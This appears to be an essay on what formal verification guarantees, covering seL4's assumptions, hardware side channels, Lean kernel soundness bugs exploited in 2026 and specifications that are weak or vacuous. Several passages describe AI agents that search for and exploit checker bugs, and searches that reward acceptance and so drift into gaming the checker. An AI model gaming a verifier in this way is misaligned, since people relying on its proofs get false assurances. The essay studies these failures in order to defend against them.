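A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Similarly, the translation lookaside buffer holds recent translations from the addresses that programs use to physical addresses. The proofs leave both out and treat memory as a single store, which is safe only if the kernel performs the right maintenance operations on the cache and the buffer at the right times.

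In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* announced a fix for a possible crash on 32-bit Arm processors. A program could use an out-of-date permission to request cache maintenance on a block of memory that no longer had an address. The kernel did not check for this, so the operation caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the system. Verified configurations had the same defect because the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct, and in this case it was not.

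Virtual memory gives each program its own set of addresses. The proofs cover the kernel's use of it to keep programs apart. The virtual memory entry concerns the kernel's own reads and writes, which virtual memory can also redirect. The developers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify the assumption by proving that the kernel meets certain conditions. The proof assistant can't check whether their list of conditions is complete, and the Foundation admits that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

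On seL4, a driver (the software that controls a device) normally runs as an ordinary program and cannot damage the kernel directly. But a disk controller or network card with direct memory access can damage it if a faulty or hostile driver gives the device the wrong address. An operator therefore has to do without such devices or use verified drivers for them. Many processors include hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes this hardware into account, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

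The Foundation already knows that the last entry is false. Only the confidentiality proof, which is about programs learning each other's secrets, depends on it. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) illustrates one of the missing routes. When two programs share a cache, one program's use of a particular part of memory can push the other's data out. The second program's access then slows down, and from this it can work out which part of memory the first one used. Work on proving that seL4 can prevent such leaks was still under way in June 2026. The seL4 Foundation announced in 2026 that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm under the published assumptions, but that proof does not cover timing leaks.

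The list has changed little. An earlier version appears in *The Proof*, an archived page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. It has the same seven entries and the same 1,200 lines of boot code, but gives about 600 lines of assembly instead of 340. The earlier version also mentions work to eliminate the assumption about devices. The newer version keeps the assumption without mentioning that work, and adds a warning that on some processors a driver can halt the system by writing to a read-only hardware register. According to both pages, nobody needs to trust the compiler if the kernel is built with suitable settings, but the newer page limits this to certain processor architectures. The entry on side channels is the same in the Foundation's December 2025 and September 2026 versions.

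### The channel of 2012

Heiser (2026) describes the hardware condition slightly differently, as "correct understanding of the operation of the hardware". The difference matters because a proof that omits some relevant hardware behavior can fail to hold on a chip that does exactly what its manual describes.

In November 2012 a team finished a proof that the seL4 kernel could prevent unwanted flows of information between isolated groups of programs. The theorem covered storage channels, in which one program leaves a trace in part of the machine's state and another detects it. The team warned that if somebody moved seL4 to a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never read, and forgot to clear them when switching between programs, the proof might still hold despite an obvious channel.

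Murray and van Oorschot recount that Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month of that warning. It was on ARMv6, the platform for which the team had already verified seL4.

The forgotten state was the exclusive monitor, which helps programs update shared data safely. An instruction called LDREX reads a value from memory and sets the monitor. Another, STREX, writes a value only if the monitor is still set, and reports whether it succeeded. seL4 did not clear the monitor when it switched from one program to another. A program could in principle send a 1 by executing LDREX just before the switch, or a 0 by leaving the monitor clear. The next program would execute STREX and read the bit from its success or failure. Two programs that seL4 was supposed to isolate could pass a message of any length by repeating this.

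The theorem was still true. The kernel never used the monitor, so the developers left it out of their model of the processor, and the model had nothing to leak through. The proof that the C code matched its specification also still held. But the conclusion people would naturally draw about programs on an ARMv6 chip was wrong.

Within months, researchers began another proof to check whether the kernel had missed any other state of this kind. They used a detailed model of Arm's instructions that Fox and Myreen had tested extensively against real processors. To prove confidentiality in that model, they had to account for every part of its state that a program could observe. This is more systematic than reading the model by hand, but it can reveal only state that the model includes.

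### Rowhammer and Spectre

The exclusive monitor was in Arm's manual for anybody to read. Two later discoveries concerned hardware behaviour that the manuals did not describe.

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly accessing some rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. Formal models of computers usually assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. An attacker who can flip a bit in another program's memory, or in the kernel's, breaks that assumption without making a forbidden write.

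Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, exploits the way processors run instructions before determining whether they should. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate it with a short piece of C code that reads element i of an array after checking that i is less than the array's length. In a simple model, one could prove that the code affects only those parts of the cache that can hold the array and the two variables involved. Suppose that the array has 16 elements and i is 1,000. The check should fail, but many processors guess its outcome to save time. A processor that guesses wrongly reads whatever is in memory where element 1,000 would be, then discards the result once the check fails. The program never receives the value, but the cache has changed, and an attacker may be able to detect the change by timing later memory accesses. A better model would include this guessing, but Murray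 and van Oorschot point out that researchers could still discover another exotic processor feature the following year.

Rowhammer corrupts data, so it threatens nearly every conclusion about a program that relies on its memory, including functional correctness. Spectre leaks information but leaves the program's results correct, so it mainly threatens conclusions about secrecy. Rowhammer contradicts the hardware entry in seL4's list, while Spectre falls under the side channels that the Foundation already excludes. Neither discovery refuted a theorem, since each theorem was about what follows if the hardware behaves as modelled, but the theorems now support conclusions about fewer real machines.

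### Who can make an assumption true

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three kinds of assumption.

- **Environmental assumptions** are conditions that the operator can impose through configuration and deployment, such as turning off a feature.
- **Attack-model expectations** are about what an attacker can do, for example that a hostile program cannot measure time.
- **Domain hypotheses** are supposed facts about the world that the system cannot control, such as that memory cells change only when something writes to them.

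A single entry in seL4's list can combine all three. Under "hardware", the operator must keep the chip within its temperature range, an attacker must not tamper with it, and the chip is assumed to match its specification. The entries on assembly and boot code don't fit any of the three well, because they concern the kernel's own code. The kernel's developers could settle them with further proofs, and have already done so for an earlier version of the boot code.

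The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An operator can check a configuration setting, but the most anyone can do about a domain hypothesis is test the hardware or choose hardware with a better record. Murray and van Oorschot say attack-model expectations create a moral hazard, because researchers who can't complete a proof can make it succeed by assuming a weaker attacker.

Meeting an environmental assumption can mean giving up a useful feature. Devices normally use interrupts, signals that make the processor stop its current work and respond. seL4 does not isolate one group's interrupts from another's, so its information-flow theorem assumes that their delivery to programs is turned off. Drivers then have to poll, repeatedly checking whether each device needs attention. Murray and van Oorschot consider this a severe restriction for many users.

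Some of those users don't need protection from leaks through interrupts. The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, for example, needs seL4 to keep its components' memory separate, but those components all come from trusted authors. Yet if its operators leave interrupts on, the theorem gives them no assurance even about memory. The existing proof may contain a version of the theorem that would suit them, but in 2018 nobody had extracted it or knew how much work that would take.

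Researchers sometimes change a design so that they can prove something about it. WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, has the advantage of agreeing on keys in a single exchange of messages. Dowling and Paterson added another message so that they could analyse the protocol with standard techniques, which removed that advantage. People who run the original protocol keep the single exchange, but the proof doesn't cover the version they run. Murray and van Oorschot borrow the term "dangling proof" for a proof about a design that nobody has implemented, and suggest extending it to proofs whose assumptions no deployed system meets.

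Such a change can even introduce a weakness. seL4's developers added a new scheduler, which decides when each group of programs runs, so they could prove there were no storage channels. They noted that it might create timing channels, which their proof could not cover.

Users bear these burdens whether or not the remaining assumptions hold, and in a large system at least one probably won't. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that a proof then loses all its value, but they know of no way to measure what is left. For seL4, what is left depends on which theorem used the false assumption. The exclusive monitor undermined the conclusion about confidentiality on ARMv6, but an engineer could still rely on the specification to predict what the kernel's C code would do.

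## How far can the proof checker and its axioms be trusted?

The exclusive monitor, Rowhammer and Spectre left seL4's theorems true and only limited what people could conclude from them. A fault in the proof checker or in an axiom can be more serious, because the theorem itself may then be false. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a nearly century-old claim about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. In September an invalid one-page Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared, which relied on a false axiom.

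### Why the kernel can be small

People write Lean proofs using tactics (small programs that build pieces of a proof), automated solvers and AI agents. All of these methods produce a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument in a simple formal language. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so Lean's kernel checks a proof by type checking the term, confirming that every step follows the rules.

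Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. To prove that 91 is not prime, a tool can search for factors by any method, but the kernel only has to multiply the factors it receives. It accepts the proof if they are 7 and 13, but if a faulty tool supplies 7 and 12, the product is 84 and the kernel rejects the term. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that this is why nobody needs to trust the automation.

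The largest of these untrusted components is the elaborator, which turns what a user types into a full proof term. It has its own type checker, separate from the kernel's. Carneiro (2024) described the checker in Lean's kernel as "a kind of backup plan" in case the elaborator has a bug, which is more likely than a bug in the kernel because the elaborator is much bigger.

After a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, a critic objected that the kernel had checked only how the term was assembled, not whether the argument holds. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of that proof, answers that for a formal proof the two checks are the same. If a sound kernel accepts a term whose type is the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis follows from the axioms the term uses.

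That answer leaves three ways for an accepted theorem to be false:

- The logic may be inconsistent, meaning that its rules allow somebody to prove a contradiction. Even a perfect kernel would then accept false theorems.
- An axiom may be false, which affects only the theorems that depend on it.
- The kernel may have a soundness bug and accept a term that the rules forbid.

A second checker can expose a soundness bug in the first, but not an inconsistent logic or a false axiom, because it would apply the same rules to the same axioms.

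### Is Lean's logic consistent?

Mathematicians usually treat a set theory called ZFC as the official foundation of their subject. Lean's logic, a version of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, is slightly stronger. It is as strong as ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. Any single Lean proof needs only finitely many of them.

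The match comes from two constructions, which are the starting point of Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. In 1997 Benjamin Werner built a model of set theory inside the calculus, and in 2019 Carneiro built a model of Lean's logic inside set theory. A contradiction in either system would therefore lead to one in the other. Logicians call such systems equiconsistent.

Two systems can be equiconsistent even if one of them proves false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". Bresolin and Mamino therefore proved a closer connection between Lean's logic and ZFC with the extra cardinals. The two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. One of their examples is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A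 mathematician who accepts the stronger set theory should also accept a correct Lean proof of that conjecture. The result does not cover some statements that people prove in Lean, such as those about all functions on the real numbers.

These results concern a mathematical description of Lean's logic, and the kernel implements a slightly different logic. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mostly for speed, and that two of them change the theory enough that Carneiro's 2019 soundness proof no longer applies directly. One is nested inductive types, which allow a data type to refer to itself inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees.

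Nobody can remove the remaining doubt by proving Lean's logic consistent in Lean. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove Lean's logic consistent, but its own consistency then needs a proof, and *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that this regress never ends. A proof of Lean's consistency in Lean would not be evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

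This is still probably the smallest of the three risks. Set theorists have worked with ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and the failures of 2026 all came from software or axioms about software.

### Axioms, "sorry" and native evaluation

Lean has three standard axioms:

- **propext**: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Classical.choice**: if a type has at least one member, a proof may pick a member without saying which.
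- **Quot.sound**: when a construction merges related objects into one class, related objects become equal.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes Lean's three standard axioms as benign. Most mathematicians use equivalent principles without comment. Axioms that people add, sometimes without realising it, deserve a closer look.

A Lean user who has not finished a proof can write "sorry" in its place. Lean then treats the statement as proved and records an axiom called sorryAx. This lets people work on the parts of a large proof in any order, but it can mislead a reader. Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof uses an earlier theorem whose own proof is only "sorry". The command #print axioms would show sorryAx, because it lists the axioms used anywhere in the theorem's dependencies.

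Native evaluation also adds axioms, though less obviously. Some proofs depend on a long calculation, which the kernel can do itself, but slowly. A user can instead have Lean compile the calculation to machine code, run it and accept the answer as an axiom. The trusted computing base then includes Lean's compiler and any faster code that a library's developers substituted for the logical definition of a function. If that code and the definition ever give different answers, the axiom may be false.

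They did give different answers in the Fermat "proof". In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits explains how it found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string. The proof uses this function to request one byte at a huge position, far beyond the end of the string.

1. By the function's logical definition, the answer is the empty string, and the kernel can confirm this.
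2. The compiled code returns the whole original string, so native evaluation produces an axiom that contradicts the definition.
3. Together these imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one.
4. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The editor showed its usual ticks, and the kernel worked correctly, because the conclusion does follow from the axioms. But `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which shows that the proof used native evaluation. Anthropic's real formalisation of the theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean, so a one-page proof should have prompted any reader to run that command.

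Readers can use the list to see what else to check, but an extra axiom does not show that a theorem is false. For example, Lean's bv_decide tactic, which settles questions about fixed-width integers such as the 32-bit ones in binary search, also relies on native evaluation, and the Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy. The list has been more precise since version 4.29, because bv_decide and the main native-evaluation tactic now add a separate axiom for each calculation. In earlier versions, the use of native evaluation appeared only as a general axiom about trusting the compiler.

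Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error behind the fault about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it. Within five days, they also removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code. Like the overflow in lean-zip's runtime, this fault was in code outside the proofs, but native evaluation let it produce a false theorem as well as a misbehaving program.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

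Lean and Rocq both have a statement called False that should be impossible to prove, so a proof of it is the standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug. In March 2026, an experiment by Stérin produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in unofficial Lean checkers. It produced none in Lean's official kernel, but one was later found there too.

On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Lean's recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs, which uses the comparator tool, was not vulnerable.

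The Collatz case was more serious. Collatz conjectured that repeatedly halving a positive integer when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". It passed Lean's kernel and also nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier run the fuzzing of lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the result to two unrelated bugs:

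- When Lean's kernel processed a nested inductive type, it discarded some of the type's arguments without checking them.
- nanoda did check those arguments, but an older version did not verify a type name in a different kind of expression.

The proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a place that Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been available for about a week, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after Gopinathan's report. They released it the same day, and the release notice, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that people could exploit the kernel bug even through comparator.

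Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

More bugs soon followed. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible soundness bug. Two of those five bugs affected people who used comparator without an additional external checker. Version 4.34.0 then fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI reported after using AI to attack the kernel. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* adds that an OpenAI agent used one of these three issues to produce two different proofs of False.

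Several of the fixes concern nested inductive types, one of the features that *Lean4Lean* had connected with earlier soundness bugs in 2024. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) describes a further restriction that rules out a class of declarations whose contents could escape the kernel's checks. A small kernel is easy to trust, and each feature developers add for speed or convenience gives people more code to review. De Moura called the Collatz bug "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", and the fix required no change to the logic.

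### What a second checker adds

A second checker can still be useful, even though the Collatz proof passed two. How useful it is depends on where the bad proofs come from, as some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose first that the faulty proofs are honest mistakes. People submit ten million of them, and each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million, independently of the other. One checker alone would accept about ten. The chance that both accept a given faulty proof is one in a trillion, so the chance that any of the ten million passes both is about 1 in 100,000.

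Now suppose that an AI agent searches for any proof that both checkers will accept. It needs 1,000 hours of computing to find a usable bug in each checker, and another 200 hours to combine the two bugs in one proof. Getting past both checkers therefore takes 2,200 hours, compared with 1,000 for one. Adding the second checker made accidents a million times rarer because the probabilities multiply, but it made the deliberate search only 2.2 times as long because the hours mostly add up.

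Real checkers are not fully independent either. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel in the Collatz case because Carneiro had ported that part from the official code. If both checkers share a bug, the agent in the example needs only 1,000 hours. But the agent needs every bug to remain unfixed at the same time, and two bugs may be impossible to combine. More checkers from different programmers therefore make the agent's task harder, if people keep them up to date.

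### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes but isn't designed to get around the system, while a malicious one may exploit bugs or disguise what it proves. The Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution, since an agent that tries thousands of variants until one passes can find a loophole even if nobody intended it to.

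| Check | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, given the files it imports | The imported files and all axioms |
| #print axioms | A list that exposes unfinished proofs and added axioms | The honesty of the imported libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | A fresh run of the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that bypassed it | The format of the stored files, and that no malicious code has taken over the computer |
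| comparator | A comparison with a trusted statement, an isolated build and, optionally, several kernels | The logic, comparator itself and the other items described below |

lean4checker is necessary because Lean programs can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. It reads the stored files and checks everything again. But Lean tactics can run any code while a project is being built, so a determined attacker could tamper with the computer before lean4checker starts.

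Comparator deals with this by separating the theorem's statement from its proof. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and the other party submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do, and then exports the proof to be checked outside. It confirms that the theorem's statement and every definition it uses match the challenge, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. The Fermat trick would fail this check if the challenge permitted only the three standard axioms. External checkers also can't verify proofs that rely on native evaluation, because they don't have Lean's compiler.

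By default, comparator relies on Lean's own kernel. Its "paranoid" option adds several independently written kernels, and the Reference says to use it whenever a proof may be malicious. Lean's kernel and independent checkers also checked the exported Riemann hypothesis proof, according to a joint statement by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

Even after the strictest check, a reader has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works, that the sandbox is secure and that no bug affects all the kernels at once. Somebody also has to make sure the statement in the challenge means what people think it means.

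The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers for Lean, had five checkers when Breitner (2026) described it in February. By late November it had 36, though some are variants of one another. Nine accepted at least one of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, and the worst accepted six. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, which is good evidence that the known bugs are gone from those two, but not that they have no others.

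A second check takes little processor time. Lean's official kernel checks Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker in the Arena takes about one minute. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted a 1.5-gigabyte AI-written proof about the equations of fluid flow. Eight did not finish checking it or did not support it, and lean4lean rejected it, which the Arena classes as a mistake by that checker.

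### Verified kernels

Developers can also prove the kernel itself correct. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, developers can use Lean to prove properties of its code. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of this checker correct and found one soundness bug in the process. The proofs did not prevent lean4lean from inheriting the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

Lean now also comes with the kernels con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. The Lean Language Reference calls both "verified kernels" and calls lean4lean "partially verified". "Verified" means that a proof checker accepted a proof about the kernel, but the reference's guide to validating proofs does not state the theorem proved or its assumptions.

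Gödel's theorem limits what S and A can be. One could prove that whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from a written definition of Lean's rules. This would rule out soundness bugs relative to that definition but leave open whether the rules are consistent. A stronger theorem would be that the kernel never accepts a proof of False. If Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can prove that in Lean for the whole logic without an extra assumption, such as the existence of enough inaccessible cardinals. Either theorem would also have to apply to the program people actually run. con-leche's users depend on a compiler and runtime, as lean-zip's do, and con-ron's users need a faithful model of its Rust code.

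Using a kernel to check a proof of its own correctness also risks circularity, because a faulty kernel might accept a false proof. The proof is more convincing if unrelated kernels accept it too. One of the Arena's large test files is named con-leche and appears to contain that kernel's own code and proofs. Both the official kernel and nanoda accept it, as do most of the other full checkers.

In the Arena's tests, con-leche and con-ron accepted no invalid proof. Each rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and gave no verdict on the other three, which involve features it doesn't support. They also gave no verdict on six of the 150 valid proofs, including a large file called cedar, apparently the proofs about Amazon's access-control language of that name. The official kernel checks that file in under three minutes, but no verified kernel can check it yet.

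### Do such bugs matter?

Paulson and Hillel Wayne, who writes Computer Things, have both said that soundness bugs hardly matter in practice. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which responds to the Collatz disproof, Paulson wrote that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs and that "a new and monstrous bug" might appear the next day. Yet people have used these systems successfully for decades.

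The Collatz bug supports this view for people writing proofs. Nobody could have triggered it by writing Lean in the ordinary way, because the elaborator checks the arguments that the kernel skipped. A person or AI model had to send a specially constructed declaration straight to the kernel. A person who makes a mistake in a long proof will almost always produce a term that the kernel rejects, and after a fix they can rerun the kernel on everything they have proved.

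AI agents can search for unusual constructions at a scale no person would attempt, and their developers often reward them for getting a proof accepted. They also write proofs that nobody reads. In the SymCrypt project, people relied on Lean's kernel to catch the agents' mistakes, which is reasonable because an accidental error is very unlikely to trigger a soundness bug. But a search that rewards acceptance can find such a bug even if nobody asked for one, so it needs a stronger check.

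The false proofs of 2026 were also unusually easy to notice. Anyone who hears of a proof of the Collatz conjecture, or a one-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, will look for a trick. But a false theorem about array bounds in a software library would look like thousands of true ones. The strictest checks are therefore worth running on AI-written proofs about software, since they usually need only a few extra minutes of computing.

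## Does the theorem say what its reader supposes?

Even comparator cannot confirm that the statement in its challenge file is the one people wanted, because their intentions are not in the file. A true theorem can still mislead its readers if its property is too weak, it is about something other than what they care about, or its conditions can never be met.

### Properties that are too weak

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. As *claimcheck* (2026) points out, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, so that a program can't satisfy it by turning 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2.

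AI models make subtler mistakes of this kind when they write specifications. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program had to pair up numbers so that the two numbers in each pair had no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even. The pair 3 and 6 meets that condition although 3 divides both, so a verifier could accept a program that gives wrong answers.

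*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input. Its tool looks for such a pair by making small changes to a program, keeping the versions that still verify and running them. Researchers had earlier exposed a similar fault in a verified distributed system by writing a small patch that switched off the code for recognising repeated requests. The patched system still verified.

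Weakness in this sense can also be harmless. If a sorted list contains the number 5 twice, one correct binary search may return the first position and another the second, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

People can test a specification much as they test a program. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a check that tests a program's guarantee against correct outputs, which it should accept, and incorrect ones, which it should reject. The pair 3 and 6 would expose the faulty condition, but only if somebody thought to include such a pair. *claimcheck* translates the formal specification back into English and has an AI model compare the result with the original request. In *claimcheck*'s Dafny examples, every specification the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

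### What lean-zip's main theorem leaves open

In ordinary notation, the main theorem about lean-zip is

*decompress(compress(d, level)) = d*

for every input d within the size limit and every compression level. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan paraphrased this as "This pair of functions is entirely correct", and then asked, "Or is it?" The bugs in that article were outside the theorem, but the theorem also promises less than the paraphrase does.

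A compressor that returns its input unchanged satisfies the equation for every d if its decompressor does the same, but it compresses nothing. A compressor that writes every byte twice also satisfies the equation if its decompressor drops every second byte.

The theorem does rule out loss of data. If two different inputs had the same compressed form, the decompressor could not return both. This is probably the most important property for someone who makes backups, but the do-nothing program has it too.

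Nobody could prove a version of the theorem that adds that the output is always smaller than the input, because no lossless compressor can achieve that. There are 65,536 possible two-byte files and only 257 shorter ones, so a program that shortened every two-byte file would have to give some of them the same compressed form. A provable theorem could limit how much larger the output may get, or show that certain repetitive inputs shrink. Engineers usually measure compression on sample files instead.

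The theorem also does not show that lean-zip uses the zlib format. Zlib data consists of a short header, a body in a format called DEFLATE, and a checksum whose most significant byte comes first. If lean-zip's compressor and decompressor both used the reverse byte order for the checksum, the mistakes would cancel out and the theorem would still be true. But lean-zip and other zlib programs would reject nearly all of each other's files.

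Other theorems in the project narrow this gap without clearly closing it. De Moura reports separate round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, another format with a DEFLATE body. These have the same form as the main theorem, so on their own they have the same weakness. Gopinathan adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the CRC32 checksum.

Stronger evidence comes from *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for AI agents. The guide doesn't name its project, but its theorem names fit lean-zip. It describes a decoder that reads one bit indicating whether a block is the last and two more indicating the block's type, as the DEFLATE standard requires. It also describes theorems that the compressor's output has a specific bit structure at each compression level, which would be false of a do-nothing compressor. If the theorems belong to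 lean-zip, they are evidence that it conforms to DEFLATE, to the extent that the decoder's definition matches the English text of the standard.

Neither de Moura nor Gopinathan mentions a theorem that lean-zip conforms to the full zlib format. De Moura's evidence that lean-zip agrees with the original library is that it passed the library's tests. Even a proof that it conforms would not show that lean-zip makes files smaller, because DEFLATE allows a compressor to store blocks unchanged, and the guide's level 0 does so.

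Senjak (2018) wrote the DEFLATE standard as a formal definition in Rocq and proved that a compression algorithm and its decompressor are inverses. With such a definition, a theorem can show that the compressor and decompressor each follow the definition, not only that one reverses the other. Senjak describes the definition itself as "well-tested", since nobody can prove that it matches the standard's English text.

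The Zstandard decompressor that ImperialViolet describes has a more informative theorem, though it leaves gaps of its own. The program builds a table of numbered states, each of which holds a symbol to output and instructions for finding the next state. The theorem is that if the construction succeeds, then:

- the table has the right number of states;
- each symbol has as many states as its probability calls for;
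- every state leads only to states that exist;
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

A fast decoder relies on these facts, and a table of arbitrary entries would not satisfy them. But if somebody swapped the contents of two different states, all four would still hold even though the table would decode some standard files wrongly. The program's unit tests would probably expose such a swap, because they compare its output with three sample tables from the official description. A function that always reported failure would also satisfy the theorem, which applies only when the construction succeeds.

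### Theorems about something else

Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length, usually so that columns line up. Hillel Wayne of Computer Things collects formally verified versions of it. Each comes with a proof that the output has the requested length, or the length of the original text if that is greater. Many readers expected the results to line up on the screen, which the proofs don't guarantee.

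A theorem does not always prove what its reader supposes. Wayne's example is a Hebrew letter with three small marks. The Lean version counts four characters where a reader sees one, so it pads the letter with three dashes too few. A stronger theorem about the number of characters would not guarantee alignment, which depends on their width. Five vertical bars and five capital Ms contain the same number of characters, but in many fonts the Ms take up far more space.

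Wayne gives several reasons why nobody proved alignment instead. The core Unicode specification, which defines the characters, is 1,243 pages long. Alignment may also depend on the font and the operating system, so it is hard even to state mathematically. When developers rely on a property that nobody proved, Wayne mostly blames the verification experts for not explaining what they did prove.

People misread proofs about security in a similar way. Suppose a program compares a guessed password with the stored one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. An engineer can prove that it accepts the right password and no other, and the theorem is true whether or not an attacker can time the program. If the password has eight lower-case letters, an attacker who learns only whether each guess is right may need 26<sup>8</sup> guesses, or about 209 billion. An attacker who can also time the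 program precisely can tell how many letters matched, and so can work out the password one letter at a time in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses.

A claim of security therefore needs a threat model, which describes the attacker and what the system must protect. UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* lists some of the questions to settle when writing one. The attacker may be far away, may run a program on the same computer or may have physical access to it. The owner may want to keep data secret, prevent changes to it or keep a service running. The answers can reasonably differ between a messaging app and an online marketplace.

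Once the threat model is explicit, engineers can make security part of S. For the password program, they could require that its running time not depend on the stored password. UW PLSE cautions that leaks like Spectre's depend on more than the program's text, so the specification has to cover the hardware too. It also cautions that a changed threat model calls for a new proof.

Murray and van Oorschot say that many academics take "secure" to mean that a system withstands an attacker with specified powers, while non-experts take it to mean that the system withstands every possible attack. They quote a 2017 workshop report's statement that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". The words in brackets limit the statement to attacks the model includes.

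### Conditions that can never be met

A theorem of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If P can never be true, the theorem is vacuous, meaning it is correct but never applies.

The simplest case is a precondition that is just "false". *KaPilot* (2026), which uses AI to write specifications for the Rust verification tool Kani, guards against this by adding "false" to the function's guarantees after a successful verification and running Kani again. No function can meet that guarantee, so the second run should fail. If it succeeds, no permitted call reaches the guarantees, and the first run succeeded without checking them.

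Real cases are usually harder to spot, because each condition looks reasonable when read alone. A hardware designer might prove that the system eventually acknowledges every request, using a model of the environment that never sends one. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) reports that Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM, typically found that about 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs on a design. Trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure covers first runs, so it doesn't estimate the rate in finished proofs. But the problem persists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including theorems whose conditions nothing can satisfy.

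A trivially true condition does not invalidate a proof if it appears only inside the proof and not in the theorem's statement. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses a condition called anyGeometry. Its name suggests a geometric fact, but it is defined as "True", and the proof's critic concluded that the whole theorem was a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* traced the proof's 1,478,219 dependencies and found that the proof passes this condition along, but found no step that extracts any information from it.

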